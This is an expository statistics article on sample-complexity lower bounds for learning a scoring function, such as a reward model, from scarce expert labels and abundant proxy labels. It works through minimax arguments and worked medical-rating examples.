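# Sample-complexity lower bounds for learning a scoring function from a cheap proxy target

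## What does it mean to learn a scoring function from a proxy target?

A scoring function assigns a number to an item as an estimate of how good the item is or how likely it is to lead to some outcome. Online shops score products before recommending them, hospitals score patients for their risk of illness, and developers of language models use scoring functions, called reward models, to train another model or select its outputs. The true target, which is the quantity the builder cares about, is often expensive to observe. Su, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, give costly experiments, long-term follow-up and expert annotation as typical reasons, and note that machine-learning systems can produce substitute labels for large datasets at relatively low cost. Such a substitute is called a proxy target. Builders often train the scoring function wholly or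 partly on the proxy, which raises the question of how many true labels and how many proxy labels any method needs to reach a given accuracy.

Suppose a company wants to score answers to patients' medical questions from 1 to 5. Experienced physicians can grade the answers, but their time is scarce, and medical students will grade far more answers for the same money. The company therefore collects a few expert ratings and many student ratings. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, with few prescriptions from an experienced doctor and many from student doctors, but it works with comparisons between answers instead of numerical ratings. The leading example in *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) is a platform that wants to predict purchases but sees few of them for any one product and many more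 clicks.

### Items, labels and scores

Write X for an item, here a question together with one answer to it, and P for the item distribution, from which items arrive at random. An expert who rates the item supplies a true label Y, and a student supplies a proxy label Z. Both labels are random even once the item is fixed, because another expert, or the same expert on another day, might have chosen a different number. Averaging over that randomness gives two functions:

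True score: f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

Proxy score: g*(x) = E[Z | X = x]

The letters n and m stand for the number of true labels and of proxy labels, and m is usually much larger than n. Label noise, σ², is the variance of a label around its average for the item. It carries a subscript where the two kinds of label differ: σ_Y² for experts and σ_Z² for students. The mismatch, δ², is the mean squared distance between the two scores:

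δ² = E[(f*(X) − g*(X))²]

These definitions assume that experts and students rate items from the same distribution P. Zhu and colleagues similarly assume that their true and proxy data differ only in the underlying reward function. This assumption can fail, as in another of Bastani's examples, where a small hospital uses a risk score that a large hospital built on its own patients, so the population changes along with the labels. A related problem arises when the score is used on items unlike those in the training data. Coverage is how well the training distribution represents the items on which the score will later be used.

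"Proxy" also has a milder sense, in which the formula for converting the proxy back to the target is known in advance. For example, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) trains a model to predict one error measure and then converts its output to another with a fixed formula, such as squaring. A student's rating can't be converted into an expert's with such a formula.

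Accuracy here means square loss. A scoring function f has expected loss E[(Y − f(X))²], and part of that loss is beyond anyone's control, since even a perfect score cannot predict which expert will be lenient today. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in their lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics*, separate out the avoidable part by adding and subtracting f*(X) inside the square. The argument takes two lines:

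E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − f*(X))²] + E[(f*(X) − f(X))²] + 2 E[(Y − f*(X)) (f*(X) − f(X))]

E[(Y − f*(X)) (f*(X) − f(X)) | X] = (E[Y | X] − f*(X)) (f*(X) − f(X)) = 0

The cross term vanishes because f*(X) is by definition the average of Y given X. The remaining terms are the expert noise, which is the same for every f, and the mean squared distance between f and f*. The second term exactly equals the excess risk of f, and it is zero if and only if f agrees with f* on essentially all items.

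The same two-line calculation applies when the company trains on student ratings alone. With Z in place of Y, the expected training loss is the student noise plus the mean squared distance between f and g*. More student ratings therefore move the fitted function towards g*, whose excess risk as an estimate of f* is δ². Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that, for preference data, even infinitely many proxy samples give at best the optimal policy for the proxy.

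### Noise averages out and mismatch does not

Suppose k students rate the same answer x independently, and the company takes their average. The expected squared distance of that average from the true score is

(g*(x) − f*(x))² + σ_Z²/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The table applies the formula to four invented answers, each equally likely, with a student noise variance of 1. The constants are exact and the entries are correct to two decimals.

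| Answer | f* | g* | Squared gap | Error, k = 1 | Error, k = 25 | Error, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Long and fluent, with a wrong dose | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.04 | 4.01 |
| Clear and correct | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Muddled and wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | δ² = 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.29 | 1.26 |

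On the last two answers, the students are right on average, so averaging a hundred of their ratings leaves almost no error. On the fluent answer with the wrong dose, the hundredth rating adds almost nothing because the students share a misconception. If expert noise also has variance 1, a single expert rating per answer has an average error of 1.00, which is lower than any number of student ratings can achieve across these four answers. Students also rank the dangerous answer above the short correct one, and adding more students would only make that ranking more consistent.

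Whether an error counts as noise or as mismatch depends on how the company chooses its raters. If each answer goes to a student chosen at random from a large pool, one student's leniency is noise and averages out over many answers, but if the same lenient student rates everything, the leniency is part of g*.

δ² is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the table, a score that ignored the answer and always returned the average expert rating of 3.0 would have an excess risk of 1.63, so the proxy's 1.25 is a modest improvement. Agreement rates also need a baseline. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) examines an even cheaper proxy, grades given by a language model. For two small models whose answers were mostly wrong, it reports high observed agreement but lower agreement after correcting for chance, since raters who mark most answers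 wrong will usually agree. δ² also doesn't show whether the proxy's errors are easy to correct. If students rated every answer about 1.12 points too high, δ² would still be 1.25, but a modest number of expert ratings would reveal the offset and the company could subtract it. Errors that vary from answer to answer in no simple pattern are much harder to remove.

Real ratings suggest that both problems occur. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated language models' answers to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings separated the models clearly, while the lay ratings were favourable to all of them and differed little between models. For ChatGPT, answers that clinicians found more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The panels were small, and part of the gap probably arises because the groups were asked different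 questions. Clinicians judged accuracy and potential harm, while the lay measures included ease of understanding and trust. Even so, the gap looks like mismatch. Recruiting more lay raters of the same kind would estimate their favourable average more precisely without bringing it closer to the physicians' view.

Expert labels are noisy as well. Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, asked 26 anaesthesia clinicians to rate answers to ten common patient questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They reported moderate agreement. Three of the 26 rated the correctness of the answer to "What if I wake up during the operation?" as poor, although the median rating was 3. They used the σ²/k rule to plan the number of raters. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.25, they calculated that 24 raters would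 estimate the average to within half a point either way with 95% confidence (1.96 × 1.25/√24 = 0.50, under a normal approximation). The true score f* is therefore the average opinion of a pool of experts. An error that all the experts share is part of f*, so collecting more of their ratings cannot reveal it.

### Worst-case risk and what a lower bound rules out

A lower bound cannot cover every method on every single problem. A rule that ignores all data and gives each answer a 3 has zero excess risk in the one world where f* equals 3 everywhere. Statisticians get around this by fixing a class of problems and judging each method by its worst case over the class. A problem here is a joint distribution of item, true label and proxy label, and a class might contain all problems in which f* is smooth, the noise stays below some level and the mismatch is at most δ². The minimax risk is the smallest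 worst-case excess risk that any method can guarantee:

minimax risk = inf over methods of (sup over problems in the class of E[(f̂(X) − f*(X))²])

Here f̂ is the function that the method returns, and the expectation runs over the training data as well as over a fresh item.

A lower bound on the minimax risk applies to all estimators, as Rigollet and Hütter note, including those with unlimited computing power and those nobody has yet devised. The proofs rely on problems that are hard to tell apart from their data. Rigollet and Hütter give the example of two bell curves of variance 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 1/n. No test can reliably tell from n observations which curve produced them, because the sample average fluctuates by about 1/√n, far more than the gap between the centres. Similarly, if two problems have different true scores but produce data that look almost the same, a method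 will return much the same function for both, so it must be wrong on at least one.

For each method, the class contains some problem on which the expected excess risk is at least as large as the bound, so nobody can guarantee a smaller expected excess risk from the class assumptions alone. The company's own problem may be far easier. If the company also knows something that the class assumptions leave out, for instance that expert opinion depends on only three features of an answer, then the relevant class is smaller and its bound may be lower.

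Turning a risk bound into a number of labels is a matter of inversion. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, define the sample complexity as the smallest number of samples for which the minimax risk is at most a target level, here written ε. Suppose a theorem states that the minimax risk with n true labels is at least c·n^(−r) for some positive c and r. Setting this at or below ε and solving for n gives

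n ≥ (c/ε)^(1/r)

If c = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, and ε = 0.05, the company needs at least 20 labels when r = 1 and at least 400 when r = 1/2. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Published bounds often leave c unspecified. Rigollet and Hütter define minimax rates only up to a multiplicative constant, so a rate of σ²d/n, where d is the number of parameters, may stand for 7σ²d/n. The missing factor of 7 is harmless when comparing rates, but for this rate it multiplies the required number of labels by seven. A bound with omitted constants shows how the requirement grows but is little help in judging whether 500 expert ratings are enough.

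Some lower bounds level off at a floor above zero as the number of labels grows, and for any ε below that floor the sample complexity is infinite. With two kinds of label, a single number can't describe how many of each are needed. Berg and colleagues, who study learners with limited memory, plot a curve of the combinations of samples and memory that reach a given risk. The analogue here is a curve of pairs (n, m), along which extra student ratings may or may not reduce the number of expert ratings needed.

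### Three data arrangements

The shape of that curve depends on which items get which labels. If the company has only proxy labels, it has m pairs (X, Z) and no expert ratings, so n = 0. It can then learn about f* only through g* and whatever it assumes about the gap between f* and g*.

With separate samples, the company has n pairs (X, Y) and m pairs (X, Z) on different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat their two sets of preferences this way. Bastani uses two linear models with separate noise terms and allows the two groups of observations to overlap. The expert sample gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of f*, and the student sample gives a much less noisy estimate of g*. A method can use the expert ratings to estimate the difference between f* and g*.

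Paired labels are items that carry both a true and a proxy label. In Su and colleagues' setting, the company holds n triples (X, Y, Z) and a larger, separate set of items with only a proxy label. The total number of student ratings, m, is then n plus the size of that larger set. Paired labels show whether Y and Z vary together on the same item, which separate samples cannot show. Suppose that, for a given answer, experts choose 3 or 5 with equal probability and so do students. The two ratings might always match, or they might be independent. Separate samples have the same distribution in both cases, but a few dozen paired ratings would distinguish them.

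Co-movement of this kind arises when both labels respond to something that X leaves out. Bastani notes that a customer's click and purchase may share noise specific to that customer, and an expert and a student might both have read a patient record that the scoring function never sees. Su and colleagues capture the relationship in the function

μ*(x, z) = E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

which is the expected expert rating once both the answer and the student's rating are known. Using true labels to learn this conversion is calibration. If Z always equals Y, then μ*(x, z) = z and a student rating is as good as an expert one. If Z and Y are independent given the item, then μ*(x, z) = f*(x) and the student's rating adds nothing to what the item already reveals. Averaging μ* over the student ratings that an item would receive gives back f*(x), so a company that has learned μ* can convert its large stock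 of student ratings into estimates of expert ones, even when the students are biased.

Pairing is easy for the company if it can choose which answers the experts see, because it can send them answers that students have already rated. Other builders don't have this choice. Bastani points out that regulation can prevent hospitals from combining data from different sources, which leaves a small hospital with its own labels and a model fitted by another institution.

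## How many samples are needed when the true target is observed?

A proxy saves money only if it reduces the number of true labels below what the builder would have needed without it. To find that benchmark, suppose the company has n expert ratings and no student ratings. Each rating equals f*(X) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the company knows the distribution P of the answers. Knowing P can only help, so any lower bound that holds under this assumption also holds for a company that has to learn about P from its data. For two functions f0 and f1, write the mean squared distance between them as

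‖f1 − f0‖² = E[(f1(X) − f0(X))²]

### Two candidate functions

The simplest lower bound comes from an argument by the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which puts numbers on how hard two problems are to tell apart. Suppose the company already knows that f* is one of two candidates, f0 or f1. Two quantities measure how similar their data are. Write P0 and P1 for the distributions of the whole dataset under the two candidates, with densities p0 and p1. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 give to the same event, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio of densities:

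TV(P0, P1) = max over events A of |P0(A) − P1(A)|

KL(P0, P1) = E₀[log(p0(data)/p1(data))]

TV ranges from 0, when the data are useless for telling the candidates apart, to 1, when the data always identify the true one. For any rule that guesses a candidate from the data, the probability of guessing f1 when f0 is true plus the probability of guessing f0 when f1 is true is at least 1 − TV.

Now let a method return some function f̂, and guess whichever candidate lies closer to it. If the guess is wrong, f̂ is at least half the distance between the candidates away from the truth, so its squared error is at least ‖f1 − f0‖²/4. The average of the two error probabilities is at least (1 − TV)/2. Multiplying the two gives

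minimax risk ≥ ‖f1 − f0‖² (1 − TV)/8

This is the square-loss case of the two-point lemma in the appendix of *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024), and its constant is exact.

TV is awkward to compute for n ratings at once, but KL is easy because it adds up over independent observations. For one rating of an answer x, the log-ratio of the two Gaussian densities is [(Y − f1(x))² − (Y − f0(x))²]/(2σ²). If f0 is true, its expected value is (f1(x) − f0(x))²/(2σ²). Averaging over answers and adding over n ratings gives

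KL(P0, P1) = n‖f1 − f0‖²/(2σ²)

Two standard inequalities, both in Scarlett's slides *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, turn a bound on KL into a bound on TV. Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). Pinsker's is tighter when KL is small, but it gives no information once KL reaches 2, because its bound is then at least 1, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1.

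Suppose σ² = 1, n = 100, and f0 equals 3 for every answer. The result depends on how far f1 is from f0. The constants in these calculations are exact.

- If f1 = 3.01 everywhere, KL is 0.005 and TV is at most 0.05. The candidates are almost indistinguishable, but confusing them costs very little, and the bound is about 0.00001.
- If f1 = 3.1, KL is 0.5 and TV is at most 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.000625.
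- If f1 = 4, KL is 50. A hundred ratings separate the candidates almost perfectly, so the bound is practically zero.

It is useful to choose candidates that differ by about the standard deviation of the average rating, which is 0.1 here. In general, setting ‖f1 − f0‖² = σ²/n makes KL equal to 1/2 and gives a lower bound of σ²/(16n). For estimating a single average, the true minimax risk is σ²/n, as Ma and colleagues note, and the sample mean attains it. The two-point bound therefore has the correct dependence on σ² and n but is too small by a factor of 16.

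### Many candidates and the role of dimension

A scoring function usually has more than one unknown parameter. Suppose f*(x) = w·x, where x now stands for a list of d features of the answer and w for a list of d weights. Suppose also that the features are scaled to have mean square 1 and that E[X_i X_j] = 0 for i ≠ j. The squared distance between two such functions is then the sum of the squared differences between their weights. A two-point bound cannot capture the difficulty of learning all d weights, because it assumes the company already knows that f* is one of two functions and only has to learn which.

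Assouad's method uses 2^d candidates, one for each corner of a hypercube. A separate coin flip sets each weight to 0 or a. Even if the company knew every weight but one, it would face a two-point problem for the last one, with squared distance a² and KL divergence na²/(2σ²). Setting a² = σ²/n makes that divergence 1/2 again, so each weight contributes at least σ²/(16n) to the expected error. Under squared loss, these contributions add up to at least σ²d/(16n). Ma and colleagues state Assouad's lemma with a slightly more careful treatment of squared loss, which gives σ²d/(8n) for the same candidates.

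Fano's method instead uses M candidates that all lie at least a distance s apart. If a method estimated f* to within s/2, the company could identify the true candidate, and picking one out of M requires about log M units of information. Let K be the average KL divergence from the M data distributions to one common reference distribution, which limits how much information the ratings supply. For square loss, Fano's lemma, as Ma and colleagues state it, implies

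minimax risk ≥ (s²/4) · (1 − (K + log 2)/log M)

The logarithms are natural. Fano's method needs many candidates that are well separated but still hard to distinguish, and neighbouring corners of the hypercube are too close together. The lecture notes *Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, Nonparametric regression* (Kandasamy, Pickens and Shimizu, 2023) present the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma as a way to choose a subset of corners that are far apart. When d is at least 8, the usual form of the lemma guarantees at least 2^(d/8) corners, any two of which differ in at least d/8 weights. Then log M, s² and K all grow in proportion to d. If a² is a small multiple of σ²/n, Fano's method also gives a bound of order σ²d/n.

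*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) explains that Assouad's method follows from a generalisation of the two-point argument that compares mixtures of candidates. The classical Fano argument doesn't fit this scheme because it uses KL divergence, whereas the others use total variation distance. Fano's method is useful when the candidates have no hypercube structure, since it needs only a count of well-separated functions.

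### Linear scoring functions

For linear functions, a different approach gives the constant as well as the rate. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) assumes that f* is exactly linear, with no limit on the size of its weights, and that the distribution of features is fixed. To get a lower bound, he draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution. The best estimator for that case has an explicit formula, and its average risk can't exceed the worst-case risk of any method. As the Gaussian widens, this lower bound approaches the worst-case risk of ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error on the training data. Least squares is therefore exactly minimax in this class for any distribution of features, provided that n ≥ d and no fixed hyperplane through the origin contains the features with positive probability.

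Mourtada then expresses the minimax risk through leverage, which measures how strongly one rating pulls the fitted score of its own answer. If ℓ is the leverage of one answer among n + 1, the minimax risk equals σ² · E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)]. The leverages of the n + 1 answers always add up to d, so the average leverage is d/(n + 1). Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is a convex function of ℓ, replacing ℓ by its average can only lower the result, and therefore

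minimax risk ≥ σ²d/(n − d + 1)

This lower bound is a theorem with exact constants. For Gaussian features with mean zero, the minimax risk is σ²d/(n − d − 1), barely above the bound. When n is much larger than d, both are close to σ²d/n. When n is only a little larger than d, both are much larger than σ²d/n: with d = 100, σ² = 1 and n = 150, the lower bound is 1.96, while σ²d/n is 0.67. If n is smaller than d, the minimax risk is infinite, because the ratings don't constrain some combination of the weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

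Suppose the company scores answers with a linear function of 100 features, σ² = 1, and it wants an excess risk of ε = 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 points on the five-point scale. Setting the rate σ²d/n equal to ε, with constants omitted, gives

n ≈ σ²d/ε = 100/0.05 = 2,000 expert ratings

The table compares the lower bounds for this case, with exact constants. Only the last row is a theorem taken directly from a cited paper. The other rows apply the lemmas above to particular candidates. The Fano row uses a² = 0.08/n, for which K is at most 4, log M is at least 8.66 and s² is at least 1/n.

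| Argument | Lower bound on the minimax risk | Smallest n the bound permits at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | 1/(16n) | 2 |
| Fano, about 5,800 candidates | 0.115/n | 3 |
| Assouad, 2¹⁰⁰ candidates | 12.5/n | 250 |
| Mourtada's theorem | 100/(n − 99) | 2,099 |

Fano's method gives the right rate here, but the numerical bound it gives is useless for planning. Mourtada notes that such information-theoretic techniques apply widely but often give loose constants. The rate σ²d/n is a good benchmark for linear functions only because his exact analysis shows that its constant is close to 1 when n is much larger than d.

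### Smooth scoring functions

A linear score may be too simple, for instance if the quality of an answer rises with its length up to a point and then falls. In his slides *Nonparametric Methods*, Kandasamy describes a nonparametric class as one that no finite list of numbers can completely characterise. His example is the class of Lipschitz functions, which satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some constant L. Such a function can have any shape as long as it never changes too quickly. Lipschitz functions have smoothness β = 1. For a larger whole number β, the class contains functions whose derivatives of order β − 1 are Lipschitz.

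Assouad's hypercube also gives the rate for these classes. This derivation omits constants, including σ² and L. Suppose the answers are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, with one axis for each of the d features, and the cube is divided into h^(−d) small cubes of side h. In each small cube, a coin flip again decides whether f* is flat or has a bump. Smoothness limits the height of a bump of width h to about h^β, since a taller bump would need steeper slopes or sharper curves.

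One bump therefore contributes its squared height times its volume, h^(2β) · h^d = h^(2β+d), to the squared distance between two candidates. The n ratings cannot reliably reveal whether a particular bump is present if n · h^(2β+d) is about 1, so the hardest case has h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). A method then gets a constant fraction of the bumps wrong. Multiplying the number of bumps by the squared error of each gives

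h^(−d) · h^(2β+d) = h^(2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d))

For β = 1, the company can achieve this rate by splitting the same cube into cells of side h and scoring each answer by the average expert rating in its cell. Differences between answers within a cell cause a squared error of about h². Each cell holds about n·h^d ratings, so noise adds about 1/(n·h^d). The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the total is again of order n^(−2/(2+d)). With one feature, this is n^(−2/3), which matches the rate in the lecture notes *Nonparametric Regression and Density Estimation* (Kandasamy, Xiong and Zhao, 2023) up to logarithmic factors.

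To reach an excess risk of ε, the company needs about ε^(−(2β+d)/(2β)) ratings. For a Lipschitz function of two features, the exponent is −2, so the company needs about 10,000 expert ratings to reach ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The table extends this calculation, also omitting constants and setting σ² = 1.

| Class containing f* | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 features | 40 | 200 |
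| Linear, 100 features | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Lipschitz, 1 feature | 89 | 1,000 |
| Lipschitz, 2 features | 400 | 10,000 |
| Lipschitz, 4 features | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Lipschitz, 10 features | 64 million | 1 trillion |
| Smoothness 5, 10 features | 400 | 10,000 |

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of features for linear functions, but exponentially for Lipschitz functions. Nobody can collect a trillion expert ratings, so a company that wants a guarantee for a function of ten features has to assume more than Lipschitz smoothness. The stronger assumption in the last row lowers the figure to 400, but that figure omits constants that depend on β and d, so it is not a realistic sample size.

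### Linear prediction without distributional assumptions

Both benchmarks assume that f* belongs to the chosen class. *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss* (Shamir, 2014) drops that assumption and asks only that the method compete with the best linear predictor, however badly a linear function fits. Items are vectors x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, labels satisfy |y| ≤ Y, and the comparison class consists of predictors w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B. R(w) is the expected squared loss. In Shamir's notation, m is the number of true labels, and Y is a bound on the labels instead of a label. His theorem states that there is a universal constant c such that, for any d, m and Y, any B ≥ 2Y and any algorithm that returns a linear predictor ŵ, some distribution satisfying these bounds has

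E[R(ŵ) − R(w*)] ≥ c · min{Y², (B² + dY²)/m, BY/√m}

Here w* is the predictor with the smallest R(w) among those with ‖w‖ ≤ B. If we write n for the number of true labels and y_max for the bound on them, the right-hand side becomes c · min{y_max², (B² + d·y_max²)/n, B·y_max/√n}. Shamir cites existing algorithms whose guarantees match this expression up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The left-hand side measures the gap to the best linear predictor in the class, so it differs from excess risk relative to f*. It can also be much larger than the squared distance between the two predictors. In an example of Shamir's, x and y both always equal 1, but the weight must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The best allowed weight is 1/2. Using 0.4 instead moves the predictions by a squared distance of only 0.01 but raises the loss by 0.11.

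The dependence on B comes from rare items, and Shamir proves it with two candidate distributions. In both, every label equals y_max, so there is no label noise. Suppose y_max = 1, B = 10 and n = 100. Under the first distribution, x always equals 0.1, and a weight of 10 predicts perfectly. Under the second, x equals 1 with probability 1/300 and 0.1 otherwise. When x = 1, a weight of 10 predicts 10 instead of 1, so the best compromise is a weight of about 7.74. A sample of 100 contains no rare item with probability (1 − 1/300)^100 ≈ 0.72, and the two distributions then produce identical data. Choosing 10 gives an excess loss of 0.068 under the second distribution, while choosing 7.74 gives an excess loss of 0.051 under the first. A larger B allows larger errors on items that the training data may not contain.

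A hypercube construction shows how the lower bound depends on the label bound, y_max. Each item has exactly one active feature out of d, and its label is +y_max or −y_max, with a slight bias toward one sign that depends on the feature. The labels have a variance of nearly y_max², so y_max² replaces σ² in the linear rate, giving d·y_max²/n. The norm bound limits the number of features that can carry a detectable bias at once to roughly B√n/y_max. When d exceeds that number, substituting it for d gives the third term, B·y_max/√n. The first term is y_max² because a company can always predict zero and lose no more than that.

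Some bound on the labels is necessary. *Distribution Free M-Estimation* (Areces and Duchi, 2025) shows that if labels can be any real number, no method can minimise squared loss with a uniform guarantee over all distributions, even when the answer is a single number between 0 and 1. A label of size n that appears with probability 1/n shifts the average by about 1, but about 37% of samples of size n don't contain it. Ratings from 1 to 5 do not have this problem, but a long-term outcome such as total medical cost might. Similarly, Shamir points out that his bound rules out useful learning at any sample size if B has no limit. This is compatible with Mourtada's finite risk for unlimited weights, because Mourtada assumes that f* is linear and fixes the distribution of features before choosing the worst weights.

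Subtracting 3 from each of the company's ratings makes y_max = 2. With d = 100 and B = 20, the two parts of the middle term, B² and d·y_max², are both 400, and setting that term to 0.05 gives n = 16,000. With B = 4, the smallest value the theorem allows, n falls to 8,320. Both figures omit the constant c, which is small in Shamir's proof (the B²/n part has a factor of 0.001), so they do not prove that the company needs thousands of labels.

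### Easy problems and unlucky samples

The benchmark of 2,000 ratings is for the worst set of 100 weights. The company needs fewer ratings if it knows that only five of the 100 features matter, even if it doesn't know which five. *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024) gives a rate of σ²k·log(p/k)/n when k out of p features have non-zero weights, under conditions that prevent small groups of features from being nearly redundant. With k = 5 and p = 100, this comes to about 300 ratings for ε = 0.05, with constants omitted. The logarithm appears because the relevant features must be found, and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of p is of order k·log(p/k).

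A fixed f* can also be easier to learn than the rate suggests, because the hard candidates change with n. In the hypercube for smooth functions, the bumps get smaller and more numerous as the company collects more ratings, so no single function is the worst at every sample size. Areces and Duchi recall a classical result that nearest-neighbour methods, which average the labels of similar items, converge to f* for every distribution whose labels have a finite mean. Without assumptions on f*, no single rate holds for all these distributions, so the company would know that its error approaches zero but not how many ratings it needs to reach a given error.

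However, an estimator with a small expected error can still have a large error on some samples. Ma and colleagues give the example of estimating one average from n labels of variance at most σ². The sample mean has the smallest possible worst-case expected squared error, σ²/n. Yet for any failure probability q up to 1/e, some distribution makes its squared error exceed σ²/(e·n·q) with probability at least q. At q = 0.01, this is about 37 times σ²/n. The median-of-means estimator, which splits the labels into groups and takes the median of the group averages, replaces the factor 1/q with a constant times log(1/q). A company that can train its scoring function only once may care more about the chance of a large error than about the expected error.

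### The same bounds for the proxy score

The same bounds apply if the company learns g* from m student ratings, with m in place of n and σ_Z² in place of σ², because the arguments don't require the labels to come from experts. If g* is linear in the 100 features and σ_Z² = 2, estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 2 × 100/0.05 = 4,000 student ratings, with constants omitted. If a student rating costs a tenth as much as an expert rating, these cost as much as 400 expert ratings. Learning f* directly takes about 2,000 expert ratings, so training on student ratings is cheaper, but it still leaves the mismatch δ².

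The number of student ratings needed depends on the shape of g*, even if f* is much simpler. If expert opinion is linear but student ratings depend on four features through a function that is only Lipschitz, the number needed at ε = 0.05 rises to about 8,000, again ignoring constants. Reward models that learn from comparisons between answers need a separate lower bound, because a comparison is not a noisy measurement of the score.

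## What can be learned from proxy labels alone?

Suppose the company cannot afford any expert ratings and trains its scoring function only on student ratings. If it knows only that the mismatch between f* and g* is at most δ², no method can guarantee an error below δ², however many student ratings it collects.

### The mismatch floor

Suppose half of the answers are short and half are long, and students give the short ones 3.0 and the long ones 4.0 on average. The experts might consider length irrelevant and give both kinds 3.5, or they might value thoroughness more than the students do and give the short answers 2.5 and the long ones 4.5. In both cases, the student ratings are the same and each student average is 0.5 away from the expert average, so δ² = 0.25. A company that returns the student averages has an error of 0.25 in either case. If it assumes the first case and scores everything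 3.5, its error is 0 when it is right and 1.0 when it is wrong, which averages 0.5.

The general proof uses the same pair of mirror images. Let h be any function with E[h(X)²] = 1, and take two candidates for the true score:

f₊ = g* + δh and f₋ = g* − δh

Both have a mismatch of exactly δ². The proxy labels depend on g* alone, so they have the same distribution under both candidates, and a method cannot respond differently to the two. For any function f̂ it might return, expanding the squares gives the parallelogram identity:

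½‖f̂ − f₊‖² + ½‖f̂ − f₋‖² = ‖f̂ − g*‖² + δ²

The cross terms have opposite signs and cancel. Since the right-hand side is at least δ², so is the average of the two errors, and therefore the larger of them:

minimax risk with proxy labels only ≥ δ², for every m

This bound is derived here. For any ε below δ², the sample complexity is infinite. The constant is exact and cannot be improved for large m, because a company that knew g* perfectly could return it and have an error of at most δ². The two-point lemma from the previous section would give only δ²/2, since TV = 0 and the squared distance between the candidates is 4δ².

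Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) state in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that, for general losses, the minimax regret is positive if two hypotheses produce the same data and no single action is optimal for both.

The proof requires that the expert score could be either above or below the student score by the same amount. In the earlier table of four answers, students gave the fluent answer with the wrong dose a 4.0 and experts gave it a 2.0. The mirror image would be an expert score of 6.0, but the scale ends at 5. Large gaps near the ends of the scale can therefore go in only one direction, and a company that uses this fact may do slightly better than δ².

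### Adding the cost of learning the proxy score

With a finite number of student ratings, the company also has to estimate g*. Write r_m for the minimax risk of that task with m proxy labels. The class includes problems in which f* and g* are identical, so a method that guarantees a small error for f* must also be a good estimator of g*. Combining this with the floor gives

minimax risk ≥ max{δ², r_m}

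For an upper bound, let the company fit an estimate ĝ with a mean squared error of at most r_m and use it as its scoring function. By the triangle inequality, ĝ is no further from f* than ‖ĝ − g*‖ + δ. Squaring this and averaging over the training data gives

risk of ĝ ≤ (δ + √r_m)²

The upper bound is never more than four times the lower one. Both hold with exact constants.

The parallelogram identity can close the gap between them. Its right-hand side contains both δ² and ‖f̂ − g*‖², and no method can keep the expected value of ‖f̂ − g*‖² below r_m for every g*. The minimax risk is therefore at least δ² + r_m if the class allows the same h for every g*. Least squares attains this value when g* is linear. Its estimate of g* is unbiased, so the cross term between the estimation error and g* − f* averages to zero, and the two squared errors add. Under the conditions of Mourtada's theorem,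 the minimax risk is then exactly δ² + r_m.

The table applies this to a case with 100 mean-zero Gaussian features, a student noise variance of 2 and δ² = 0.05. In this case, r_m = 200/(m − 101). The constants are exact.

| Student ratings, m | r_m | Larger of δ² and r_m | Minimax risk, δ² + r_m | (δ + √r_m)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.203 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
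| 400,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.0505 | 0.061 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The number of student ratings the company needs, m, rises quickly as ε approaches the floor. It is 4,101 for ε = 0.1, 20,101 for ε = 0.06 and 200,101 for ε = 0.051.

Bastani proves a bound of the same form, but only for least squares on proxy data, whereas the floor above covers every method. Error here is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. The worst-case expected error is at least the larger of half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and proxy weights, and an estimation term of d·√(σ_Z²/(2πm)).

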